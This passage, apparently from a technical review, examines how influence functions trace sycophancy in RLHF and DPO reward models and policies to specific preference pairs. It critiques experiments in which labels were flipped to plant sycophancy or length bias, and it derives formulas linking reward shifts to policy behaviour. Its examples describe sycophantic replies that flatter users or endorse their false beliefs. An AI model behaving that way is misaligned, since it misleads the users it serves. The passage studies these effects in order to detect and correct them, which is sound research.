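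They then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 4.17% of the pairs (about 626), so that the label favoured the more sycophantic response. According to their appendix, they did this where the original chosen response scored lower for sycophancy by less than 1.5 points. That may be a slip, because this rule should have changed far more than 4% of the labels. In the validation pairs from the same source, the chosen response was the less sycophantic one 16% of the time, and most pairs were tied. If the rule was "more than 1.5 points", the planted labels are the blatant cases and the task was easier than it sounds.

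The reward model was a LoRA-tuned Llama-3-8B, and the target quantity was its loss on 171 validation comparisons in which annotators had chosen the less sycophantic response. The researchers used the same ratings to select these comparisons and the labels to flip, so the target measures exactly the trait they planted. Someone investigating a real dataset would rarely have a target that matched the trait so closely.

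In a parallel experiment, Min and colleagues introduced a length preference by flipping 6.56% of the labels (984) to favour the longer response. Their target was a set of 2,629 comparisons in which the chosen response was the shorter one.

### What an AUC of 0.711 means

The influence scores separated planted from untouched labels with an AUC of 0.711 for sycophancy and 0.800 for length. AUC (the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate) is the probability that a random planted label gets a higher score than a random untouched one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

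But untouched labels outnumber planted ones by 23 to 1. With an AUC of 0.711, the average planted label has 28.9% of the untouched pairs ranked above it, which is about 4,150 pairs. Min and colleagues also report average precision, and the true negative rate at the threshold that catches 80% of the planted labels. The last two rows of this table follow from that rate:

| | Length, influence | Sycophancy, influence | Sycophancy, confidence only |
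|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.800 | 0.711 | 0.585 |
| Average precision | 0.237 | 0.121 | 0.064 |
| Average precision of a random ranking | 0.066 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Share of the data to read to find 80% of planted labels | 37% | 52% | 71% |
| Share of the pairs read that are planted | 14% | 6% | 5% |

To compute average precision, one goes down the ranking, records the share of planted pairs so far at each planted label, and averages these shares. The value of 0.121 is almost three times the chance level, so planted labels are more concentrated near the top of the list. But a reviewer who wanted to find 80% of them would have to read over half the dataset, and only one in sixteen of the pairs they read would be planted.

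The last column ranks pairs by how little probability the trained model gives to the recorded label. This ranking uses only the factor $1-p_i$ from the influence formula and does only slightly better than chance, so most of the detection comes from the rest of the formula. Two methods that compare a pair's activations with those of the validation pairs did no better than this ranking (0.560 and 0.533), even though the researchers picked the best of the model's 32 layers for them after seeing the results.

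Influence functions find planted errors much more easily in simpler data. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) reports that influence functions caught over 90% of the wrong labels in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a false-positive rate below 1%. At a corruption rate of 4.17%, about 80% of the flagged labels would be real errors, compared with 6% in the sycophancy experiment. Wrong labels were less clearly separated from correct ones in CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. A label that favours the warmer of two acceptable replies contradicts very little of the other data, unlike a 7 labelled as a 1, which contradicts thousands of other 7s.

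Some of the labels counted as false positives in the sycophancy experiment do favour sycophancy, even though the experimenters didn't plant them. Annotators had chosen the more sycophantic response in 150 of the 1,071 validation pairs. If the training pairs are similar, about 2,100 of the untouched labels also favour sycophancy, and an accurate influence method should rank many of them highly. Min and colleagues print the four pairs that raised the loss most. Only one has a planted label, but they judge the chosen response sycophantic in all four.

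### The comparison with GPT-4o

The influence method's true positive rate was 14.8% above GPT-4o's and 11.9% above Gemini-1.5-Pro's at the same false positive rate. Min and colleagues showed each language model three example pairs in which the more sycophantic response lost, then asked it to pick the "most helpful and honest response" in each training pair. They counted a label as flagged if the model disagreed with it. Giving Gemini up to 50 examples didn't help.

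This baseline could have been stronger. The same two language models had also rated the responses for sycophancy, and those ratings determined which labels to flip, so using them would have recovered every planted label. Assuming again that the training pairs resemble the validation pairs, a list of all pairs whose chosen response has the higher sycophancy rating would contain about 2,700 pairs, 23% of them planted. That list is much shorter than the one influence scores give. This comparison unfairly favours the ratings, because they were used to choose the planted labels. Still, it suggests that asking a language model directly about sycophancy may work better than calculating influence for finding labels that openly favour a sycophantic response. Influence scores are more useful for pairs that increase sycophancy without displaying it.

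### How the choice of target changes the ranking

The target set can be small enough for a team to write or check by hand. When Min and colleagues drew random subsets of the validation comparisons, 50 were enough for useful detection of either bias. AUC stopped improving at about 50 comparisons for length and 100 for sycophancy.

The content of the set matters far more. For length, replacing the comparisons won by the shorter response with comparisons won by the longer one lowered the AUC from 0.800 to 0.202. Reversing the second ranking would give an AUC of 0.798, so both sets identified length about equally well, and the choice between them only determined which direction counted as harm. Sycophancy detection also got worse when the target comparisons favoured the more sycophantic response or were a mix of both kinds.

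Detection also gets worse when the target set comes from another source. Min and colleagues repeated the length experiment with 145 comparisons from HelpSteer2, a dataset with more varied prompts from real ChatGPT users and responses from a newer model. The AUC fell to 0.620, barely above the 0.616 from confidence alone in that experiment. If 50 comparisons are usually enough, the smaller set can't explain much of the drop. They didn't test another source for sycophancy, where detection is weaker to begin with.

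This makes it hard to trace sycophantic agreement in particular. A good target would be a set of questions with known answers, where the user suggests a wrong one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses material from a test set of this kind, which adds sentences like "I think the answer is {incorrect_answer}, but I'm really not sure" to trivia questions. But trivia questions look very different from the conversations in HH-RLHF, and the HelpSteer2 result suggests that this difference would make the ranking worse.

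The 171 comparisons match the training data but don't isolate sycophantic agreement. The rating instructions combined flattery and bias toward the user's opinion in a single score. The top four pairs mostly show flattery, sympathy and apology, and none of their chosen responses endorses a false claim. In one pair, a user asks whether they can sand off dried super glue. Both responses advise against it, but the chosen one first adds "so sorry to hear about your issue". In another, a user correctly names asthma as an effect of air pollution, and the chosen response calls this "a great example" while the rejected one calls it "a nice start".

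The pairs at the other end of the ranking, which did most to lower the loss, have a similar problem. In one, a user asks whether they can leave the vanilla extract out of a chocolate cake. The chosen response says that vanilla is essential and that they "should definitely not omit it". The rejected response says that it's their choice, which is surely better advice. Training on this pair makes the reward model less sycophantic by the measure used here, but it does so by rewarding unwarranted contradiction.

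### Relabelling the flagged pairs

Min and colleagues also tested whether correcting the flagged labels improves the reward model. They swapped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs, retrained, and measured how often the new model agreed with the annotators. They did this separately for the 171 comparisons won by the less sycophantic response and the 150 won by the more sycophantic one. The last column combines the two results to give the share of all 321 comparisons in which the reward model prefers the more sycophantic response:

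| Training labels | Accuracy, less sycophantic response chosen | Accuracy, more sycophantic response chosen | Model prefers the more sycophantic response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.6% | 74.0% | 54.5% |
| With planted labels | 55.6% | 74.0% | 58.3% |
| Planted, then top 2.09% relabelled | 62.0% | 73.3% | 54.5% |
| Planted, then top 4.17% relabelled | 62.0% | 69.3% | 52.6% |
| Planted, then top 6.26% relabelled | 71.9% | 68.0% | 46.7% |

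The annotators preferred the more sycophantic response in 46.7% of these comparisons. A reward model trained on their original labels scored it higher in 54.5%. The planted labels raised this rate by almost 4 points, and relabelling the top 6.26% lowered it to the annotators' rate.

Most of the relabelled pairs weren't planted. An average precision of 0.121 is possible only if fewer than half of the top 626 pairs are planted, and the true share is probably much lower. The researchers therefore offset the planted bias largely by changing labels they had not previously altered. They suggest that this also removed some sycophancy bias already in HH-RLHF. The relabelling could equally have added a bias in the opposite direction, which would explain why accuracy fell from 74% to 68% where annotators preferred the more sycophantic response.

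The improvement is also likely to be overstated, because Min and colleagues calculated the scores to find labels that raise the loss on these 171 comparisons, then used the same comparisons as the test. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) warns that influence scores may overfit to the validation set used to calculate them. The planted labels also caused a net change of only 12 comparisons out of 171, and Min and colleagues report no error bars for these results.

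### Labels that nobody planted

To search the real labels, Min and colleagues trained reward models on the original annotations and took the 100 pairs with the highest influence scores for each target. Four people, two of them co-authors, then judged these pairs and 100 random ones. They saw the responses in shuffled order without the original labels, and picked the more helpful and honest one or declared a tie. A pair counted as mislabelled if their choice contradicted the original annotator's.

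| Target | Pairs | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Top 100 | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length | Random 100 | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy | Top 100 | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Sycophancy | Random 100 | 33 | 59 | 8 |

The paper's highlighted result, 47 mislabelled pairs among those flagged against 13 among random ones, comes from the length target. With the sycophancy target, both the flagged and the random pairs contained more errors than with the length target. The difference between them was 22 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13 points. Flagged pairs were 1.7 times as likely to be mislabelled as random ones, compared with 3.6 times for length.

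The survey also asked about helpfulness and honesty, not sycophancy, so a flagged pair could count as mislabelled because the annotator had missed a factual error unrelated to flattery. Influence methods are good at finding label errors in general. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) looks for them with self-influence, which measures how much extra weight on an example would lower that example's own loss. This requires no target, and wrong labels tend to score high because the rest of the data contradict them. To show that the errors found with the sycophancy target were related to sycophancy, the survey would have needed a third group, such as the 100 pairs whose labels the model assigned the lowest probability.

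The flagged pairs that Min and colleagues print look sycophantic, but again mostly in tone. In one, the user says they looked up the assistant's answer about two banks and found it correct. The chosen response begins "Wow, thanks for doing that research", and the rejected one is merely polite. In another, a user correctly points out that the assistant's information about Myanmar's government is out of date. Both responses apologise, and the chosen one adds a long declaration of support for the country's people. In the third, which is about whether "God bless" is a good sentiment, the chosen response says "I personally agree". These labels could lead a reward model to favour effusive replies, but none of the three rewards agreement with a false claim.

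Natural bias is also harder to find than planted bias because somebody has to judge whether the annotator made a mistake, whereas a planted label is known to have been altered. That judgement is difficult in HH-RLHF, where Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the agreement annotators reward is often appropriate.

### Removing pairs instead of relabelling them

In the sycophancy survey, 36 of the 100 flagged labels were correct. Swapping all 100 would fix 55 errors and introduce 36 new ones, whereas removing the pairs would only lose some good data. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data and found that removal usually worked better than swapping. None of the 13 uses influence functions, but one flags the pairs with the smallest reward gap, which is close to the confidence baseline above. Yeh and Li trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on HH-RLHF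 and had a separate reward model score its responses. The average score was 6.00 without cleaning, 6.33 after removing the flagged pairs and 5.25 after swapping their labels.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias used their conjugate-gradient influence scores to choose which training pairs to remove, working with pairs of summaries from TL;DR, a public OpenAI dataset. They chose their validation pairs at random, so they were looking for pairs that harm accuracy in general, and the study does not measure sycophancy. Removing the 10% of training pairs with the most harmful scores and retraining raised accuracy by 1.5% over training on the full dataset. This gain isn't statistically significant with 1,000 test pairs, though at this level removing pairs by influence score did better than removing random pairs or those flagged by gradient dot products.

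The dot products were better at finding helpful pairs. When Fein and Aranguiz-Dias removed the 30% of pairs that the dot products ranked as most helpful, the retrained reward model did no better than chance. When they removed the 30% that influence functions ranked highest, its accuracy was about 56%. They suggest that helpful pairs lie in flat regions of the loss, where the curvature correction changes little, and harmful pairs in steep regions, where it matters. If so, the two methods' rankings should match more closely for helpful pairs than for harmful ones, but they matched more closely for harmful ones.

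Two features of the setup limit how far the study's results apply to other data. To save computation, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias dropped the original posts, so the reward model had to judge summaries without the text they summarised. They also kept only pairs in which at least one summary was 24 tokens or fewer. Many of the remaining labels must have been nearly unpredictable from the summaries alone, and a label that depends on the missing post looks like noise.

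### Whether a flipped label is a cause

Detection experiments count how many altered labels a method finds, so a method that measured causal effects perfectly could still do badly. In the worked example with 80 pairs, the influence scores are almost exact for single pairs. But if we treat the 30 pairs that favour agreement as the ones to detect, these scores give an AUC of 0.8, and none of the 30 appears in the top ten, which are all quality mistakes. An AUC of 0.711 therefore doesn't measure how accurate the influence estimates are. It may fall short of 1 partly because some altered labels had little effect and some unaltered ones had a large effect.

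As a group, the planted labels made the reward model more sycophantic, and their effect seems large for their number. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped random labels in HH-RLHF and needed to swap 16% of them to halve the average reward gap in one small model and 33% in another. Random swaps push the model in many directions and partly cancel. The 4.17% of labels planted in the sycophancy experiment all pushed the same way, and they lowered accuracy on the relevant comparisons by 7 points. This comparison is rough because the two studies measure different things.

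In the same study, one bias did not come from the labels that seem to favour it. As the share of swapped labels rose to 50%, at which point the labels carry no information, the correlation between reward and response length grew from 0.16 to 0.39, although nobody had planted a preference for length. The reward model seems to rely on surface features when the labels no longer carry information about quality. If something similar happens with an agreeable tone, ordinary annotation noise would increase sycophancy, and correcting the labels that openly reward flattery would not remove that increase.

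A bias can also be spread across nearly all the labels. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model made of readable criteria to preferences from Gemma, a Google language model that was following Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Those principles discourage sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was still positive. The study's remedy is to force the weight on each undesirable trait to be zero or negative regardless of the labels, which doesn't require finding any pairs.

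Influence scores can still help with a diffuse bias if researchers use them in bulk. In a second experiment, Min and colleagues simulated an expert and a non-expert who both judge responses by correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity but weight these qualities differently. The expert labelled 432 pairs from HelpSteer2, and the non-expert labelled 8,218, agreeing with the expert's preferences about 73% of the time. The researchers trained a reward model on the non-expert's labels, calculated each label's influence on the loss over the expert's pairs, and split the labels at the median score. They trained a simple classifier to separate the helpful half from the harmful half using differences in the four qualities, and its weights became the non-expert's new labelling rule. Agreement with the expert rose by 15.8%, even though the median split counted half of the labels as harmful and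 many of those must have been correct. The four qualities did not include sycophancy, but a sycophancy rating would be straightforward to add.

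## From preference pairs to the behaviour of the trained policy

The experiments with flipped labels measured sycophancy in a reward model, but users talk to the policy. A change in the reward affects the policy only through responses that the policy might write. Suppose a preference pair raises the scores of replies that open with lavish thanks by 0.5 and changes no others. If the policy writes one such reply in a billion, they will remain too rare for users to notice. If it writes them one time in ten and the KL penalty has a weight of $\beta = 0.1$, full optimization raises their share to 94%. A pair's influence on the reward model is therefore a poor guide to its influence on the policy unless one also knows what the policy tends to write.

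### The pair gradient under DPO

DPO trains the policy directly on the pairs, so the influence formula applies to the policy without an intermediate step. The gradient of the DPO loss on pair $i$ is, as before,

$$\nabla\ell_i = -\beta\,(1-p_i)\,d_i, \qquad d_i = \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_c|x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_r|x)$$

Here $p_i = \sigma(M_i)$, where $M_i = \beta\log\rho_c - \beta\log\rho_r$ is the implicit reward margin. The gradient has the same form as a reward model's, with $\beta d_i$ in place of $u_i$, but the factor $1-p_i$ has a different meaning because the margin measures how far the policy has moved since DPO began. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise notes that DPO's preference between two responses depends on policy-to-reference ratios rather than on the probabilities themselves.

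Suppose the reference policy gives a sycophantic answer 90% of the time and a truthful one 10% of the time, and annotators chose the truthful answer. After training, the split is 75% to 25%. The odds of the truthful answer have tripled, so the margin is positive ($0.1 \times \ln 3 = 0.11$) and the pair counts as correctly ranked under DPO's implicit preferences. But the policy still gives the sycophantic answer three times as often as the truthful one, so a researcher tracing behaviour should measure the policy's own probabilities rather than rely on the implicit preferences.

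Every margin is zero at the start of DPO, so the gradient for every pair starts with a factor of 0.5. All else equal, a pair that rewards agreement the policy already favoured initially changes the policy as much as a pair that goes against its existing tendencies. Such a pair can therefore make a sycophantic policy more sycophantic.

The role of $\beta$ is easy to misread from the gradient. A smaller $\beta$ shrinks each step, which suggests that single pairs matter less. But it also flattens the loss. The Gauss-Newton curvature is $\beta^2 K$, with $K = \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\,d_j d_j^\top$, so the influence score becomes

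$$\mathcal{I}(i) = \frac{1-p_i}{\beta}\,\nabla m^\top K^{-1} d_i$$

For the same values of $p$, a smaller $\beta$ makes each pair more influential because the policy has to move further to reach a given margin. If annotators prefer one kind of response 75% of the time, the best margin is $\ln 3$. To reach it, the odds of that response must triple when $\beta = 1$, but must grow by a factor of $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, when $\beta = 0.1$.

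A short training run may stop long before that, and then the plain dot product, which grows with $\beta$, can be more accurate. The curvature is a hundred times smaller with $\beta = 0.1$ than with $\beta = 1$, so a fixed damping constant that was harmless for a reward model could outweigh it. LESS, which *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) adapts to DPO, compares only the directions of gradients, so $\beta$ and the margin have little effect on its scores.

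### From a shift in reward to a shift in behaviour

In the two-stage route, the pair first changes the reward model. Giving pair $i$ an extra weight $\epsilon$ changes the score of any response $y$ to prompt $x$ at the rate

$$\delta_i(x,y) = -\nabla r(x,y)^\top H^{-1} g_i$$

This is the ordinary influence score with the reward of one response as the target. With the shifted reward, the optimal policy for the KL-regularized goal becomes

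$$\pi_\epsilon(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\big((r(x,y)+\epsilon\,\delta_i(x,y))/\beta\big)}{Z_\epsilon(x)}$$

Take the logarithm and differentiate at $\epsilon = 0$. The reference policy drops out because it doesn't depend on $\epsilon$. The derivative of $\log Z_\epsilon$ is the average of $\delta_i/\beta$ over the policy's own responses, so

$$\frac{d\log\pi(y|x)}{d\epsilon} = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\delta_i(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}\big[\delta_i(x,y')\big]\Big)$$

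A response becomes more probable if the pair raises its score by more than the average. Now let $S(x,y)$ measure the sycophancy of a response. Multiplying the last equation by $\pi(y|x)\,S(x,y)$ and adding up over responses gives the change in expected sycophancy:

$$\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[S(x,y)\big] = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}\big(S(x,y),\,\delta_i(x,y)\big)$$

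Averaging over prompts gives the pair's influence on the whole behaviour. The factor $1/\beta$ matches the one in the DPO score.

If $S$ is 1 for a sycophantic response and 0 otherwise, and the policy is sycophantic with probability $q$, the covariance equals $q(1-q)$ times the amount by which the average shift among sycophantic responses exceeds the average shift among the others. The pair therefore has no effect on a prompt where the policy is always or never sycophantic. A shift that raises all scores equally also has no effect, so the reward's arbitrary constant doesn't matter.

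The formula doesn't require $S$ to be differentiable. The earlier reward-model targets needed a margin or a loss as a substitute for the flip rate, but here $S$ can be the verdict of a grader who reads each response. Researchers can also reuse the rest of the influence calculation. They would sample several responses to each prompt from the trained policy, grade them, and compute the vector

$$v = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}\big(S(x,y),\,\nabla r(x,y)\big)\Big]$$

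Replacing $\nabla m$ with $v$ gives the influence of each preference pair on the policy's sycophancy, using the same stored pair gradients.

In the worked example with 80 pairs, the sycophantic and the truthful answer had the same score. If these are the only two answers, the fully optimized policy gives them exactly as often as the reference policy does. Removing one of the 30 agreement-favouring pairs lowers the sycophantic answer's score by about 0.033. The effect on behaviour depends on $\beta$ and on the reference policy:

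| Sycophantic answers before removal | $\beta$ | Pairs removed | Estimated change (points) | Exact change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 1 | −8.3 | −8.4 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 1 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 10 | −83.3 | −48.3 |

The same pair can change sycophancy by 8 points or by less than half a point. The last row shows that the policy adds further error to the linear estimate. The estimate predicts a drop of 83 points from 50%, which is impossible, even though the estimated change in the reward model's weight was only about a fifth too small. With a small $\beta$, even modest groups of pairs can move the policy outside the range where the estimate works.

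Real training doesn't find the exact optimum. The usual algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimization). In each round, the policy writes a batch of responses, called rollouts, and the reward model scores them. PPO then converts each score into an advantage, an estimate of how much better the response was than expected, and takes a few small gradient steps that make responses with a positive advantage more likely. Developers may stop after a limited number of rounds, so the policy may only partly reflect a change in the reward. PPO also doesn't reinforce a response that the policy never samples, however high its score would have been.

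The covariance formula also treats every prompt separately, whereas a real policy shares its parameters across prompts. A pair that changes the reward only for medical questions could make the policy more deferential about history. Each round of training also affects the next. If a pair makes the policy slightly more agreeable early on, later batches will contain more agreeable responses for the reward model to score. Two runs with the same reward model can therefore produce different policies, and no formula based only on the final reward can account for the difference.

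### Bias in the reward and drift in the policy

The covariance above concerns one pair. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derive a related result for the reward as a whole. They compare the optimized policy with the policy from which training starts. Let $A$ be 1 if a response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. With $\beta$ again as the weight of the KL penalty, their result for a single prompt is

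$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(A,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

Optimization increases sycophancy exactly when endorsing responses have a higher average value of $e^{r/\beta}$ than correcting ones. When optimization is weak (large $\beta$), this reduces to the mean-gap condition, under which sycophancy rises if the starting policy's endorsing responses have a higher average reward than its correcting responses.

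Average scores can be a poor guide to the policy's behaviour under strong optimization, because the exponential gives a few very high scores enormous weight. Suppose the starting policy endorses the false belief half the time and all corrections score 1. Of the endorsements, 99% score 0 and 1% score 10, so they average 0.1. With $\beta = 10$, sycophancy falls slightly, to 48%, but with the stronger optimization of $\beta = 1$ it rises to 99%, even though corrections still have the higher average score. Pairs that produce a few extreme scores could therefore affect the final policy more than pairs that shift the average.

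Shapira and colleagues trace the mean gap back to the preference data. For each comparison between an endorsing and a correcting response, they take the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the endorsing one, then average these values across comparisons. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly, the mean gap is positive if and only if this average is. The average can be negative even when raters usually favour the endorsing response in most comparisons. For example, if they favour it 60% of the time in nine comparisons and 1% of the time in a tenth, the average is slightly negative, so the reward is higher on average for correcting responses.

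The theory implies that, with unlimited data and a reward model that can give every response its own score, only these mixed comparisons can create the gap. That would make source pairs much easier to find. The worked example meets neither condition. Its ten most influential pairs each compare two responses that agree with the user equally, and they have influence because all the pairs share the same two weights. Real reward models also share parameters, so searching only mixed pairs could miss important sources.

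To measure how often sycophantic responses earn higher rewards, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests or defends a wrong answer. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 responses endorsing the wrong answer and 64 correcting it, then scored all 128 with public reward models. The endorsing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged a previous answer than when the user tentatively suggested one.

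The next test used best-of-N selection, which samples $N$ responses from a policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive reward gap and fell on prompts with a negative one. This confirms the predicted direction, but the test is fairly easy to pass because rewards determined both the prompt groups and the selected responses. The main uncertainty was whether a gap measured on one model's instructed responses would also hold for another model's ordinary ones.

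A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the same model before PPO, even though the reward models favoured correction on most prompts. Larger score gaps on the other prompts, a few extreme scores or PPO's imperfect optimization could each explain this.

The proposed correction is to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of every response that endorses a false belief. For a single prompt, the smallest penalty that prevents an increase in sycophancy is

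$$\lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\ \beta\log\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\,|\,A=1\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\,|\,A=0\big]}\right\}$$

where both averages are over the starting policy's responses. In the example with rare high scores and $\beta = 1$, the penalty is 4.4. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies no more sycophantic than the starting one, this penalty gives the policy closest to the one ordinary training would have produced. A single penalty for all prompts would be more practical, and the paper derives that version as well.

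They didn't test the correction. It needs a detector that recognises when a response endorses a false belief, and the policy might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The correction also only stops sycophancy from increasing, so it helps less when supervised fine-tuning has already made the policy sycophantic, as Yang and colleagues found. But it doesn't require source pairs, so developers could use it even if the bias is spread thinly over the dataset.

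### Influence scores across the training stages

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) applied influence scores to each stage of preference-based training. They trained three Pythia models and Llama-7B on about 100,000 examples from HH-RLHF, first by supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses and then by either PPO or DPO. They traced toxicity, stereotypical bias, machine ethics, truthfulness and privacy, but not sycophancy.

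Li and colleagues mention sycophancy only as a possible explanation for one result. To measure bias, they asked the models whether they agreed with 1,152 statements containing stereotypes. The share of "yes" answers rose from under 40% to over 80%, mostly during supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the preference data had made the models more inclined to agree with users.

The ethics results fit a simpler version of this explanation, in which the model has a general tendency to say "yes". The model had to judge whether each of 983 actions is against human morality. All of them are, so saying "yes" more often improves the score, and the error rate fell from 56.8% to about 40%. The same tendency would also produce more bias. It may not be sycophancy, because the prompts present the stereotypes as statements to evaluate and not as the user's beliefs. Repeating the bias test with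 each statement attributed to the user, and then to someone else, would help to distinguish sycophancy from a general tendency to say "yes".

Li and colleagues computed attribution scores with DataInf, using the ordinary language-modelling loss for supervised fine-tuning, the Bradley-Terry loss for PPO's reward model, and the DPO loss for DPO. They measured each training example's influence on the loss for pairs of outputs from before and after the stage in question, so the scores should indicate which examples drove the change. Because they had trained all the weights, they first converted the models to LoRA form by matrix factorization.

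The PPO influence scores estimate how each preference pair affects the reward model's scores for the policy's outputs, but not how those rewards change the policy's behaviour. The covariance formula would supply an idealised version of that missing step. The DPO influence scores apply to the policy itself, so sycophancy is easier to trace with DPO.

To summarise each stage, the researchers divided all the scores by the largest one and averaged them. For the two larger models, these averages ranged from −0.018 to 0.124. The researchers interpreted a higher value as a larger average contribution to the change in behaviour, but the averages don't measure this because, as in the worked example, the scores would average zero at the minimum of the training loss, however much the data had changed the model. A nonzero average means that the model was not at a minimum, and it describes how further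 training on the same data would change the behaviour.

Li and colleagues justify the method partly by noting that the loss functions are convex. The preference losses are convex in the score gap, but not in a neural network's parameters. As evidence for the influence scores, they point out that the averages fit the benchmark trends and that hand-picked harmful examples mostly scored as expected. This is weak support for the individual scores, particularly for a behaviour as subtle as sycophancy, though those scores may still be informative.

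### Attributing behaviour to rollouts

Another line of research applies attribution to the rollouts that PPO trains on. According to *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the usual methods don't fit this setting because influence functions assume a fixed dataset, while in PPO each rollout changes the policy and therefore which rollouts come next. Sampling a response is also random and not differentiable. The paper therefore considers one round at a time and scores each rollout by a gradient dot product.

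They used these scores to make a 2.7-billion-parameter language model less toxic. Removing the rollouts with negative scores, about half of all rollouts, cut total training time to roughly a quarter. They acknowledge that the scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, because the method ignores how a removed rollout would have affected later rounds.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimate those later effects in *RL-IF*. Removing a rollout changes the parameters, and this affects both how later gradient steps move them (the optimization effect) and which rollouts the policy samples later (the sampling effect). Their estimator follows a small change through both. They tested it on two simulated robots by removing subsets of the data from two consecutive rounds and retraining. The estimated and actual effects had rank correlations of 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn,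 which includes neither effect. Leaving the sampling effect out of the estimate made almost no difference.

Liu and colleagues caution that the sampling effect, which is the harder one to reason about, may not be small everywhere, and two rounds give it little time to build up. Correlations of about 0.2 also leave most of the differences between subsets unexplained.

*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) applies the idea to reasoning. For each batch, the policy writes eight solutions to each of 64 problems. The method, I-PPO, computes the dot product between the gradient of the PPO loss on each solution and the gradient of the ordinary language-modelling loss on a validation set of correct worked solutions. It discards solutions with a negative dot product and gives more weight to those with a large positive one. In tests on mathematics, physics and everyday social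 reasoning with five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, I-PPO was significantly better than the alternatives in 36 of 45 comparisons. For the largest model, the share of correct solutions to grade-school maths problems rose from 56% with ordinary PPO to 68% with I-PPO.

Discarded solutions that reached the right answer were more likely to contain flawed reasoning, so the scores helped identify flaws that a reward for correct answers misses. Some of the improvement may come from the validation solutions, which give I-PPO information that the reward alone does not.

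Shu and colleagues describe the validation solutions as human-preferred, but the study contains no human comparisons and doesn't measure sycophancy. A preference pair records a choice between two responses and exists before training begins, whereas a rollout is a single response the policy generates during training. A rollout has a reward instead of a label, and PPO discards it after a few gradient steps. Another run with a different random seed would produce different rollouts from the same preference pairs.

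This limits what rollout scores can explain. Suppose a policy learned to give in to "That's wrong!" from 500 rollouts in which it gave in and received a high reward. Attribution could identify those rollouts, but the high rewards came from the reward model, which had learned from preference pairs to reward giving in. Deleting the 500 rollouts would not change the reward model, so it would go on rewarding giving in just as highly.

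The two kinds of attribution can be joined, at least for a single gradient step. Suppose the advantage of rollout $k$ is its reward minus the average reward of the rollouts for the same prompt. Extra weight on preference pair $i$ then changes that advantage at the rate $\delta_i(x_k,y_k) - \bar\delta_i(x_k)$, where $\bar\delta_i$ is the average shift over those rollouts. For one step of plain policy-gradient training with learning rate $\eta$, the pair's effect on a target $m$ is

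$$\eta\sum_k\big(\delta_i(x_k,y_k) - \bar\delta_i(x_k)\big)\,\nabla m\cdot\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_k|x_k)$$

The first factor is the pair's influence on the rollout's relative reward, and the dot product is the rollout's influence on the behaviour. This would show which preference pairs led to the 500 capitulations, but it requires a separate influence calculation for the reward model, and errors in either calculation affect the result.

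Even the link from rollouts to behaviour may be hard to establish. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour with a known cause in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and trained it with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt. Ranking training steps by gradient size, without reference to the behaviour, found the responsible steps at more than four times the chance rate. On two of three random seeds, this matched or beat the best method that used the behaviour. After Nautiyal controlled for the fluency of the responses, the results for individual rollouts varied between seeds.

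## Checking influence scores by retraining

An influence score predicts what would happen if developers retrained the model with a different weight on one preference pair, so the direct way to check it is to retrain. The earlier experiments, which used the scores to find planted labels or rollouts, give weaker evidence that the scores are accurate.

### What to retrain

Leave-one-out retraining is the most direct test. Researchers retrain the model without pair $i$ and compare the actual change in the target quantity with the predicted change, $-\mathcal{I}(i)$. After doing this for enough pairs, they can correlate the predicted and actual changes.

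Retraining on random subsets tests all the scores together. Researchers draw subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$, each containing, say, half of the pairs, and train a model on each. Influence scores add up, so the predicted target for a subset is the sum of its pairs' scores plus a constant. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues used to evaluate TRAK, is the rank correlation between these sums and the results:

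$$\text{LDS} = \text{rank corr}_{\,j=1,\dots,M}\Big(m\big(\theta(S_j)\big),\ \sum_{i\in S_j}\mathcal{I}(i)\Big)$$

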